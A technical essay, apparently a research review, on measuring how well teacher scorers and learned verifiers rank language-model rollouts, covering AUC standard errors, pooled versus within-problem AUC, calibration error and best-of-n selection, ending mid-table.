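An incorrect solution moved the student in nearly the same direction as a second correct one. Changing only the final answer had little effect, because answers made up 2.3% of the student's tokens on image problems and 0.7% on text problems. 69% of the rollouts reached the limit of 1,024 tokens before stating an answer, and Qiu and Agarwal used the same limit in their main training runs. When a training rollout stops before its answer, the teacher has no final answer to score, so the student has to learn from the steps before it.

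Radevski and colleagues didn't calculate an AUC, so we don't know how well their teachers ranked complete rollouts. Their result suggests that a teacher can still get useful methods from seeing a solution with a wrong ending, provided that much of the reasoning is sound. They note that their incorrect solutions were probably near misses, since the larger model could also solve each problem. Solutions that are wrong from the first step might do more harm.

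### How precise an AUC from 120 rollouts is

Small samples make it hard to say which of two teachers ranks rollouts better. In *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, for example, the 4B teacher had an AUC of 0.704 and the 8B teacher 0.690, so each ordered about 70% of pairs correctly. Both AUCs come from the same 17 correct and 103 incorrect rollouts by Qwen3-1.7B.

The 4B teacher's student also gained more from the new training method, finishing 7.38 points above ordinary distillation, compared with 1.02 points for the 8B teacher's student. But the 8B teacher's student improved more over the untrained student's 29.02%, reaching 58.38% compared with 51.76% for the 4B teacher's student. The paper draws no strong conclusion from the AUCs, which is reasonable given their standard errors.

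Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error in 1982. For an AUC of $A$, with $n_1$ successes and $n_0$ failures,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random successes both outscore the same failure, and $Q_2$ the probability that one success outscores two random failures. The formula approximates them by $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For the 4B teacher this gives

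$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.21 + 0.76 + 8.78}{17 \times 103}} \approx 0.075.$$

The 8B teacher's standard error is also 0.075. The two 95% intervals are about 0.56 to 0.85 and 0.54 to 0.84, so both teachers appear to rank better than chance, but their AUCs could be anywhere from mediocre to good.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having so few successes. Ten times as many failures with the same 17 successes would reduce the standard error only to 0.072, while ten times as many successes with the same number of failures would reduce it to 0.031. On hard benchmarks, precision therefore depends more on the number of correct rollouts than on the total.

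The overlap of the two intervals doesn't settle whether the teachers differ. Both scored the same rollouts, so an unusually easy success is likely to raise both AUCs, and that shared luck cancels when we subtract one from the other. If $r$ is the correlation between the two AUC estimates, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}.$$

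The standard error of the difference is 0.106 if the two teachers' estimates are unrelated, 0.047 if their correlation is 0.8 and 0.024 if it is 0.95. A paired comparison estimates this correlation from the rollouts, which requires both teachers' scores for each one. The observed difference of 0.014 is almost certainly too small to distinguish from zero, since the correlation would have to exceed 0.99 for it to reach two standard errors.

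Counting pairs leads to the same conclusion. The 17 successes and 103 failures form 1,751 pairs, and the 4B teacher ordered about 25 more of them correctly. Each success is in 103 pairs, so moving one success past a quarter of the failures in the ranking would account for the entire difference.

Even the standard error of 0.075 is probably too small, because the formula treats all 120 rollouts as independent. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so if the rollouts were spread evenly, there were four per problem, and the 17 successes could have come from as few as five problems. Rollouts of the same problem tend to share difficulty, vocabulary and often method, so their scores and outcomes are likely to be similar. In the extreme case where all four rollouts of each problem had the same score and outcome, the sample would amount to roughly five successes and 25 failures. The standard error would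 then be about 0.14, and neither AUC would be clearly above chance.

A bootstrap that resamples whole problems can account for both the pairing and the clustering. Calculating the difference between the two teachers' AUCs on each resample gives an interval for that difference. With successes on only a handful of problems, the interval would still be rough. New problems that the student can sometimes solve would help more than extra rollouts of the same 30 problems.

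## A constant difficulty estimate with an AUC of 0.715

A pooled AUC can be well above 0.5 even when the difficulty estimate contains no information. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried to predict how hard a task is for AI agents before running any agents on it, because a single attempt at a long task can take hours. As a check on the metric, they gave every task the same difficulty and got an AUC of 0.715.

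The data cover 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in areas such as software engineering, mathematics, web navigation and cybersecurity. They include 497 agent configurations, each combining a language model with a scaffold, the software through which the model uses tools. The mean success rate was 53.9%.

### The Rasch model

Krsteski and Meyer estimated difficulty with the Rasch model, which comes from the theory of examinations. It gives each agent $a$ an ability $\theta_a$ and each task $t$ a difficulty $\beta_t$, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

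$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_a-\beta_t)}}.$$

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. An agent one point above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and an agent two points below it succeeds 12% of the time. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change these success rates, so Krsteski and Meyer fixed the scale by setting the average ability to zero.

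They fitted abilities and difficulties to the observed successes and failures, then used $\theta_a - \beta_t$ as a score for each attempt. Its AUC was 0.937. This is a ceiling rather than a test of prediction, because the same outcomes served for both fitting and scoring. They then replaced the fitted difficulties with worse ones:

| Difficulty estimate | AUC | Spearman's ρ with fitted difficulty | Pairwise accuracy within benchmarks |
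|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 0.937 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average of the task's benchmark | 0.806 | 0.519 | 0.000 |
| Same for every task | 0.715 | undefined | 0.000 |
| Fitted values, shuffled | 0.610 | −0.011 | 0.500 |

### What the constant's AUC measures

The AUC compares a random successful attempt, by agent $a$ on task $t$, with a random failed attempt, by agent $a'$ on task $t'$. With $\hat\beta$ for the estimated difficulty, and leaving ties aside,

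$$\text{AUC} = P(\theta_a - \hat\beta_t > \theta_{a'} - \hat\beta_{t'}).$$

If every task has the same estimated difficulty, the two $\hat\beta$ terms cancel:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\theta_a > \theta_{a'}).$$

If we pair a random successful attempt with a random failed one, the AUC of 0.715 is the chance that the successful attempt came from the more capable agent. It is above 0.5 simply because more capable agents succeed more often.

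Suppose a strong agent solves eight of ten tasks and a weak agent solves three of the same ten. With a constant difficulty estimate, the score depends only on the agent, and the strong agent's is higher. Pairing each of the 11 successes with each of the nine failures gives 99 pairs. In 56 of them, the strong agent succeeded and the weak agent failed, and in six the reverse happened. In the other 37, both results come from the same agent, so the scores are tied. With half credit for ties, the AUC is (56 + 18.5)/99, or about 0.75, although the score contains no information about the tasks. With only one agent, every pair would be tied and the AUC would be 0.5.

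Benchmark averages reach 0.806 because some benchmarks are harder than others, but they don't help a developer identify the hard tasks among the candidates for a new benchmark.

The shuffled difficulties do worse than the constant because they add noise to the comparison of abilities. An agent one point ahead in ability loses that lead if its task happens to receive a difficulty two points higher than the other agent's. If both differences are roughly normal, the fall in AUC from 0.715 to 0.610 implies that the shuffled difficulty differences have about 1.8 times the spread of the ability differences.

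Multiplying the shuffled difficulties by 0.01 would bring the AUC back to almost 0.715, although the tasks would stay in the same random order. Changing the final scores without changing their order leaves AUC the same, but difficulty is only one part of each score, so rescaling it can change that order. Making a poor difficulty estimate nearly uniform can therefore raise its AUC, much as it can improve an uninformative teacher's Brier score.

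Pairwise accuracy has a different flaw here because it gives no credit for ties. In this study, it is the share of task pairs from the same benchmark that the estimate puts in the same order as the fitted difficulties. The constant ties every pair, so it scores 0.000. A perfectly reversed estimate would also score 0.000, but changing the sign would raise its score to 1 and leave the constant's at 0. With half credit for ties, the constant and the shuffled estimate would both score 0.5.

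Krsteski and Meyer then predicted each task's difficulty relative to the rest of its benchmark, and judged the predictions by rank correlation. Their best set of features predicted difficulty modestly well, with a ρ of 0.399 on new tasks from benchmarks included in training and 0.225 on benchmarks left out of it.

### Baselines for agents and tasks

Krsteski and Meyer criticize *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026), which used AUC to evaluate predictions of which coding tasks an agent would solve. The criticism is only partly fair, because the paper also reported a baseline that used each agent's average success rate and ignored the task.

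| Benchmark | Agent's success rate only | With task features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.123 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.107 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.069 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.060 |

Compared with the baseline, the task features improved prediction much more on SWE-bench Pro than on Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though the final AUC is higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The final AUCs alone are therefore misleading, but the same table includes the baseline for comparison.

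Ge and colleagues also tested the opposite baseline, which used each task's average success rate and ignored the agent. For new agents, it reached an AUC of 0.852 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.839 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which would be considered high in most papers.

### Teachers that only recognise easy problems

A test of a teacher scorer usually involves a single student, so the problems vary but the student's ability doesn't. Suppose the student attempts an easy problem and a hard problem eight times each, and succeeds seven times on the easy one and once on the hard one.

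| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Pooled AUC | AUC within each problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher P | all rollouts 0.9 | all rollouts 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Teacher Q | successes 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13; failure 0 | success 15; failures 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 0.563 | 1 |

There are 64 success–failure pairs. Teacher P orders 49 of them correctly because it scores successes on the easy problem above failures on the hard one. It orders one pair incorrectly and gives tied scores in the 14 pairs where the success and failure are on the same problem. Teacher Q orders all 14 same-problem pairs correctly, but only 22 of the 50 pairs that span both problems.

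Teacher P has a much higher pooled AUC than Teacher Q, but its scores don't help a developer choose between rollouts for the same problem. If the developer keeps one rollout per problem using Teacher P, the kept rollouts succeed 50% of the time on average, the same as without a teacher. Teacher Q's top-scoring rollout succeeds on both problems.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* gives the general formula. If a share λ of the success–failure pairs comes from within problems, then

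$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}.$$

For Teacher P, λ is 14/64 and the AUC between problems is 49/50. λ is close to zero in tests with many problems.

As an extreme example, the same paper scored each of 192,315 solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1 using the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This score doesn't use the solution's content, yet its pooled AUC was 0.873. Leaving out a success lowers the success rate of the remaining attempts, and leaving out a failure raises it. Every failure therefore scores higher than every success on the same problem, so the within-problem AUC is exactly 0 on every mixed group.

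Scores that do depend on the solution can have a similar weakness. Earlier research reported that a model's activations after only four tokens could predict whether its answer would be correct. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* reconstructed this result with a pooled AUC of 0.849 on mathematics problems. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, the AUC was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527), so the predictor had mostly learned which problems were easy.

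Other scores keep much of their discrimination when difficulty is constant. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the confidence models stated in words had an average AUC of 0.74 after adjusting for difficulty, and a method that also drew on past attempts had 0.79. The adjustment reduced the method's lead from 0.08 to 0.05, so part of its apparent advantage came from recognising difficulty. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a weaker result for a predictor based on internal activations, which had within-question AUCs of 0.65 and 0.64 in two tests of about 1,000 questions each. This was above chance but below the predictor's overall AUC on every dataset.

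### Averaging AUC over groups

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, calculated AUC within groups and then averaged it. They used templates for word problems, such as one about peeling and cooking food, and created 1,000 variations of each by changing names and numbers. If template $j$ has $n_{1j}$ correct and $n_{0j}$ incorrect answers, their average is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_j n_{1j}n_{0j}\,\text{AUC}_j}{\sum_j n_{1j}n_{0j}}.$$

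Each template is weighted by its number of correct–incorrect pairs, so the result is the share of all such within-template pairs that are in the right order. Mondorf and colleagues excluded templates that the model always or never solved, which have no such pairs and would have had zero weight anyway. Giving them no weight avoids the distortion that zero-filled groups probably caused in Yu and colleagues' averages.

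Perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model, ranks answers in the reverse order of average log-probability, so results for perplexity bear directly on teachers that score by average log-probability. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers, correct ones had the higher average log-probability in only 44% to 48% of pairs on the three datasets. A measure of how far an answer's internal activations lay from those of known correct answers to other variations did much better, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.80. Answers to different variations are less comparable than rollouts of one problem, since some variations may have harder numbers. That effect was probably small, because scores computed from the question alone had AUCs of only 0.49 to 0.54.

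The weights can change which teacher has the higher average AUC. In the earlier example, Teacher X averaged 0.750 and Teacher Y averaged 0.723 when both problems counted equally. With pair weights, Y averaged 0.783 and X averaged 0.652, because Y ranked better on the evenly split problem, which had more pairs.

With pair weights, one mixed group of eight responses counts at most 2.3 times as much as another. In groups of 1,000, an evenly split group has 250,000 pairs and a group with a single failure has 999, so the first counts 250 times as much. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, which sampled hundreds of responses per question, shows how the choice of weights can change the result. For the model Gemma 4-26B, one certainty score had a within-question AUC of 0.568 with equal weights and 0.498 with pair weights. The score apparently worked better on questions with lopsided splits than on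 evenly split ones, which neither average would have shown on its own.

Medical statisticians met the problem earlier. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) predicted deaths after brain injury among 2,081 patients at 35 European centres. The average within-centre AUC ranged from 0.75 with equal weights to 0.84 with weights based on the estimated precision of each centre's AUC. Weighting centres by their number of pairs made the average depend heavily on two of them.

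Precision weights are a poor choice for small groups of rollouts. Under Hanley and McNeil's formula, a group of eight with a perfect ranking has an estimated standard error of zero, so it would receive infinite weight. Van Klaveren and colleagues recommend a random-effects average, which allows the true AUC to differ between centres. Their average was 0.77, with a range of 0.60 to 0.95 for a new centre. For teachers, equal weights suit training that treats every problem alike, and pair weights suit questions about the typical success–failure pair, but it is easy to report both averages.

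In education research, the issue also predates language models. Pelánek showed in *Measuring Predictive Performance of User Models* that AUC has different properties depending on whether researchers compute it over all of a learning system's data, average it over students or average it over skills.

### When pooling is right

Van Klaveren and colleagues chose the within-centre AUC because doctors decide which of their own centre's patients to treat. By the same reasoning, pooled AUC is sometimes the right measure. For example, if an agent attempts each task once and a person reviews the attempts with the lowest scores, the reviewer is choosing among attempts at different tasks. A score that is lower for harder tasks is then useful even if it can't rank two attempts at the same task.

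Deciding how much effort to spend on each problem is another such case. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* used the model's certainty over its first 1,000 tokens to decide how many answers to sample. Sampling stopped once 32 answers had passed a certainty threshold, or at 256 answers in total. This generated 82% fewer tokens than always sampling 256 answers, while majority-vote accuracy fell only from 78.71% to 78.44%. To evaluate this use of certainty, the paper compared pairs of questions with different success rates. The question with the higher average certainty was the easier one 74% of the time.

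A teacher used in this way still has to outperform a predictor that uses only the problem and takes less compute. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a baseline that used the model's identity and simple features of the question, such as its topic and length, had an AUC of 0.83 on held-out problems. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of the solution raised the AUC to 0.85, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.17. The test was too small to rule out a useful gain, though a developer with those results would have little reason to use the extra tokens.

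## Learned verifiers that match on one metric and differ on another

A learned verifier is a model that predicts whether a rollout succeeded, which is useful where tests are slow or unreliable. Shum, Hui and colleagues (*SWE-RM*, 2025) trained such verifiers for software agents and found two that were almost equally good at choosing the best of several rollouts. When they used the verifiers' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, the student trained with one verifier improved steadily, while training with the other collapsed.

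Each verifier reads everything the agent did on a task, together with the final code change, and answers YES or NO to whether the agent solved it. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Shum and colleagues tested the scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with 32 rollouts per issue.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
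| Gain from keeping the highest-scoring rollout | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.095 higher than B's | – |
| Expected calibration error | about a third of B's | – |
| Reinforcement learning | steady improvement | instability, then collapse |

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares scores with success rates in bins. Shum and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins. If bin $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ rollouts, with mean score $\bar p_m$ and success rate $o_m$, then

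$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,|o_m - \bar p_m|.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) resembles the reliability term of the Brier decomposition but uses absolute differences instead of squared ones. Overconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel underconfidence in another, so ECE is never smaller than the gap between the overall mean score and the overall success rate.

Scorer A from the eight-rollout example ranks perfectly, but its mean score is 0.775 and 25% of its rollouts succeed. Its ECE is 0.56 if each bin includes its lower edge and 0.54 if each includes its upper edge. A scorer that always gives 0.25 has an ECE of 0. The two near-uniform scorers, which give 0.24 and 0.26 in opposite orders, both have an ECE of 0.005 because all their scores fall into one bin and ECE ignores the order within a bin.

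ECE can also change a great deal without much effect on selection. Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on different ratios of successful to failed rollouts and tested them on rollouts by the model Qwen3-Coder-Max:

| Successes to failures in training | AUC | ECE | Success rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
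| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The ECE varies by a factor of more than four, but the success rates differ by at most 2.4 points, or 12 of the 500 issues. The best selector has the third-best ECE.

### Why selection and training can disagree

Best-of-n selection depends only on which rollout scores highest, whereas training uses every score. Suppose a student produces eight rollouts, four of which succeed, and two verifiers each assign the scores 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.2. The first verifier ranks the four successes highest. The second ranks one success first, then all four failures, then the other three successes.

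Both verifiers select a successful rollout, but the orderly one has an AUC of 1 and the scrambled one has an AUC of 0.25. When the scores are used as rewards, GRPO subtracts the group's average, here 0.55, from each score before rescaling. After the subtraction, the orderly verifier's scores total +0.8 for the successes and −0.8 for the failures. The scrambled verifier's scores total −0.4 for the successes and +0.4 for the failures, so training on them favours the failures overall.

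Verifier B had a milder version of this problem. On eight randomly chosen issues, it often gave low scores to successful rollouts and high scores to failed ones, so the two groups' scores overlapped. Verifier A separated the groups more clearly.

This fits the collapse, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the AUC or the calibration was responsible, since B was worse on both. The verifiers were also trained on different data. Each had 20,000 training examples, but A's came from several sources and student models and had two successes per failure, while B's came from a single source and had four failures per success. Training students with the 2:1 and 1:8 verifiers from the table above would be a cleaner test, since their AUCs are only 0.017 apart.

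Shum and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that calibration matters in its own right. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\nabla \log \pi(\text{rollout})\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction that makes the rollout more likely. They argue that a perfectly calibrated score gives the same average update as the true outcomes. That isn't true in general. A verifier that gives every rollout the success rate of its task is perfectly calibrated. But the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over a student's own rollouts is zero, so this verifier produces no update on average, whereas the true outcomes normally would.

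Poor calibration can also be harmless. Adding 0.3 to every score can raise the ECE by 0.3 but leaves the average update unchanged. Errors do damage when they differ between rollouts of the same task, and neither ECE nor pooled AUC isolates these errors. The AUCs in *SWE-RM* are pooled over all 16,000 rollouts, so part of A's lead could come from recognising easy issues. A within-task AUC would be more informative, especially because the students in the paper's main experiments learned with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares rollouts of the same task.

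Those experiments used the final SWE-RM verifier, trained on about 100,000 examples, and a weaker one trained on 5,000. Shum and colleagues describe the weaker verifier as comparable at selection but worse in AUC and calibration. The table gives the students' success rates in per cent on four other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weaker verifier | SWE-RM | Unit tests | Tests plus SWE-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
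| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 12.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 22.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 21.0 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| Multi-SWE-bench mini | 10.0 | 18.8 | 18.5 | 20.0 |
| Terminal Bench | 15.0 | 31.3 | 30.0 | 32.5 |

The student trained with the weaker verifier did far worse everywhere. Rewards from SWE-RM alone worked about as well as rewards from the tests, and combining the two worked better than either. On SWE-bench Verified, the combination reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone.

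AUC can't explain the gain from the combination. The combined reward is the verifier's score plus 1 if the rollout passes the tests, plus 0 if it fails, and minus 0.5 if it is unfinished. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, a failed rollout never receives more than a successful one. Measured against the test results, the combined reward therefore has an AUC of 1, just as the tests alone do. The verifier changes the gap between the rewards of passing and failing rollouts, and it separates rollouts with the same test result, but AUC measures neither effect.

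### Two ROC curves with the same area

Many different ROC curves have the same area under the curve (AUC). An ROC curve plots $T$, the share of successes that score above a threshold, against $F$, the share of failures that do, as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The start of the curve, near $F = 0$, describes the top of the ranking.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for a single problem, the accuracy of best-of-n selection depends only on the student's success rate π and this curve:

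$$\text{accuracy}_n = 1 - (1-\pi)\,n\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{n-1}\,dF, \qquad \psi(F) = (1-\pi)(1-F) + \pi\,(1-T(F)).$$

Here $\psi(F)$ is the probability that a random rollout scores below the threshold. For a failure to rank first, the other $n-1$ rollouts must all score below it, which explains the power of $n-1$. The integral adds up these chances over all positions a failure can have in the ranking.

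With two rollouts, the formula reduces to $\pi^2 + 2\pi(1-\pi)\,\text{AUC}$, so AUC settles the matter. With more rollouts it doesn't. Take two verifiers with an AUC of 0.75:

- The success detector scores half of the successes above everything else and can't tell the other half from failures. Its curve starts at $T = 0.5$ and rises in a straight line to 1.
- The failure detector scores half of the failures below everything else and can't tell the other half from successes. Its curve rises from 0 to 1 by $F = 0.5$ and then stays flat.

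If 25% of rollouts succeed, the accuracies are:

| Rollouts to choose from | Success detector | Failure detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| 4 | 49.8% | 39.2% |
| 8 | 70.5% | 40.0% |
| 32 | 98.8% | 40.0% |

More rollouts help the success detector because it only has to identify one success. The failure detector soon has plenty of rollouts that it hasn't ruled out, but only 40% of them are successes, and it can only pick among them at random.

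Dorner and colleagues show that the limit for large n depends on the curve's slope at the origin. If the curve starts at zero with slope $\alpha$, the odds of success approach $\alpha$ times their original value as n grows. The failure detector's slope is 2, so its odds rise from 1:3 towards 2:3, a 40% chance of success. If the curve starts above zero, as the success detector's does, the chance of success approaches 100%.

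Verifiers' results with a few rollouts are therefore a poor guide to their results with many. For one problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from Qwen3-1.7B. Several verifiers performed almost identically when choosing from up to three answers, but diverged when choosing from more. Over the whole GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters also performed similarly with few answers, but a gap appeared as the number of answers grew.

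*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a bound for verifiers that only accept or reject, where the system submits a random accepted rollout. Compared with a verifier that accepts the same share of correct rollouts and no wrong ones, the success rate falls by at most n times the average share of wrong rollouts accepted, where n is the number of rollouts. If that share is 0.1%, the loss is at most 0.8 percentage points with eight rollouts, but with 500 rollouts the bound only limits the loss to 50 points.

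Selection can get worse as rollouts are added. Dorner and colleagues prove that this requires a non-concave ROC curve, meaning that some group of higher-scoring rollouts succeeds less often than a lower-scoring group. In *SWE-RM*, verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes made worse selections as the number of rollouts grew. Shum and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar rollouts, since a single failed rollout with a mistakenly high score can be selected over successful ones.

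*SWE-RM* also compares two real verifiers with similar AUCs but very different selection results. On rollouts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which succeeds 51.6% of the time without selection, the older SWE-Gym verifier had an AUC of 0.776 and SWE-RM had 0.783. Selecting from 32 rollouts with the SWE-Gym verifier gave a success rate of 51.2%, no better than without selection, while selecting with SWE-RM gave 62.0%.

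The shape of the curve is one possible reason. Another is that both AUCs are pooled across issues, while selection happens among rollouts for the same issue. The SWE-Gym verifier also accepts at most 32,000 tokens. Only 12.5% of rollouts fit within that limit in a test of context lengths by Shum and colleagues, so the verifier may have been unable to score many of the rollouts it had to choose from.

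The top of the ranking matters in training too, once the student has had time to adapt. Dorner and colleagues consider a reward of 1 for any rollout that scores above a fixed threshold and 0 for the rest, with a penalty for moving away from the original student. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best student behaves like the original one with every rollout below the threshold thrown away. Its accuracy is the original student's success rate among rollouts above the threshold, so a verifier that gives its highest scores to failures would limit what training can achieve.

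### A verification step that changed the order

A medical question-answering experiment improved ECE while AUC mostly fell. Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, asked Qwen2.5-7B to play a lung specialist, answer exam questions and state its confidence, $C$. The model then wrote four factual questions about its own explanation and answered each one twice, without the explanation and with it. If a share $I$ of the four pairs of answers disagreed, the new score was

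$$S = C(1-I).$$

The questions came from two exam collections, MedQA and MedMCQA, and four simulated specialists had disagreed on most of them. Arrows in the table point from the value before verification to the value after it.

| Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 100 | 52.0% | 0.886 → 0.430 | 0.374 → 0.185 | 0.537 → 0.678 |
| MedQA, 250 | 54.4% | 0.899 → 0.424 | 0.355 → 0.178 | 0.574 → 0.556 |
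| MedMCQA, 100 | 45.0% | 0.907 → 0.440 | 0.469 → 0.323 | 0.501 → 0.437 |
| MedMCQA, 250 | 42.8% | 0.897 → 0.460 | 0.469 → 0.271 | 0.536 → 0.503 |

ECE fell on all four sets. AUC fell by 0.018, 0.064 and 0.033 on three of them and rose by 0.141 on the other.

Martinez explains that verification compresses the scores towards the model's actual accuracy. Compression alone can't lower AUC, however, because, as *Ranking the best instances* points out, a strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged. The order changes because verification reduces some scores more than others. Four invented answers show the difference:

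| Answer | Confidence | Halved | Consistent pairs | Verified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 of 4 | 0.48 |
| Right | 0.92 | 0.46 | 3 of 4 | 0.69 |
| Wrong | 0.88 | 0.44 | 3 of 4 | 0.66 |
| Wrong | 0.84 | 0.42 | 2 of 4 | 0.42 |
| **ECE, five bins** | 0.40 | 0.05 | | 0.11 |
| **AUC** | 1 | 1 | | 0.75 |

The original confidences average 0.90, but only half the answers are right. Halving the confidences brings their average close to the accuracy and keeps their order. Verification also lowers the average, but because a model can be consistently wrong, it moves the first right answer below a wrong answer with a more consistent explanation.

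In the real data, the stated confidences averaged about 0.9. A single inconsistent pair removes a quarter of the score, so if most confidences were close to that average, one such pair would outweigh nearly any difference in confidence. The AUC after verification would then be roughly the AUC of consistency alone. On the larger MedMCQA set, the AUC after verification was 0.503, so consistency was practically no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

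The scores probably also became more spread out, since a confidence of 0.9 can turn into 0.9, 0.675, 0.45, 0.225 or 0. On the smaller MedMCQA set, the mean confidence after verification was within 0.01 of the accuracy, but the ECE was still 0.323. Overconfidence at some scores and underconfidence at others cancelled out in the average.

The changes in AUC are small for sets of this size, and the 95% intervals before and after verification overlap on every set. Each benchmark's two sets also apparently came from the same pool of about 280 questions, so they would share at least 70. A rise of 0.141 on one MedQA set and a fall of 0.018 on the other are therefore more likely to reflect noise than a difference between the questions.

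The improvement in ECE is better supported, although two of the published intervals look wrong. On both MedMCQA sets, the original ECE of 0.469 is above the upper end of its interval, which is 0.443 for one set and 0.439 for the other. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.457 and 0.469 on the two sets, and ECE can't be smaller than that gap, so the error is probably in the intervals.

### How combining specialists restored the ranking

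The full system has four simulated specialists, each with its own verified score. For each answer, it adds up the scores of the specialists who chose it, then picks the answer with the largest total. If all four agree, the final confidence is the highest of their scores. Otherwise, it is a weighted average of the mean and the lowest score among the specialists who chose the winning answer, with more weight on the mean when that answer has more votes.

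Suppose every specialist starts with a confidence of 0.9. On one question, all four choose the right answer, and their verified scores are 0.45 for the lung specialist and 0.675, 0.675 and 0.9 for the others. On another question, the lung specialist chooses a wrong answer with a score of 0.675, one colleague chooses the same answer with a score of 0.45, and the other two each choose something else. The lung specialist's scores alone rank the wrong answer above the right one, 0.675 to 0.45. The combined confidences rank them correctly, with 0.9 for the right answer and 0.51 for the wrong one. One specialist's poor result on four consistency questions matters less when others reach the same answer with more consistent explanations.

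| Questions | One specialist, verified | Four, not verified | Four, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 100 | 0.678 | 0.578 | 0.645 |
| MedQA, 250 | 0.556 | 0.587 | 0.630 |
| MedMCQA, 100 | 0.437 | 0.541 | 0.518 |
| MedMCQA, 250 | 0.503 | 0.562 | 0.594 |

These AUCs recovered on the three sets where verification had lowered them. Martinez credits agreement between specialists, which seems plausible, but the full system also gave different answers, and its accuracy on the larger MedQA set was 59.2% instead of 54.4%. Some of the change in AUC may therefore come from having different answers to rank. The AUC intervals again overlap, and the full system took about four times as long to run as one verified specialist.

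On MedMCQA, adding verification to the four specialists lowered accuracy from 52.0% to 50.0% on the smaller set and from 46.8% to 44.0% on the larger one. Evidently, wrong explanations can outweigh correct ones when they are consistent.

### Brier score, ECE and AUC reported together

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, report all three metrics alongside selection accuracy. Their verifier reads a model's internal activations for up to 64 answers to the same problem at once, so it can use agreement between answers. They compared it with the same design reading one answer at a time, on mathematics problems by three student models:

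| Student and test | Answers read together | AUC | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME | 1 | 0.975 | 0.074 | 0.069 | 60.5% |
| | 64 | 0.990 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 1 | 0.956 | 0.077 | 0.044 | 45.5% |
| | 64 | 0.986 | 0.051 | 0.064 | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 1 | 0.729 | 0.132 | 0.094 | 16.7% |
| | 64 | 0.951 | 0.057 | 0.043 | 37.8% |

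Reading 64 answers together improved AUC, Brier score and selection for all three students, and ECE for two of them. ECE was slightly worse for Qwen3-1.7B, but it varied too much between runs for the difference to be meaningful. It is unsurprising that the metrics mostly agree here, because the verifier gained useful information and its training objective, like the Brier score, rewards accurate probabilities.

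A simpler method in the same experiments made all three metrics worse and selection slightly better. Weighted voting adds up a basic verifier's scores for each distinct answer and divides by the total for the problem. With four rollouts per AIME problem, the results were:

| | Basic verifier | With weighted voting |
|---|---|---|
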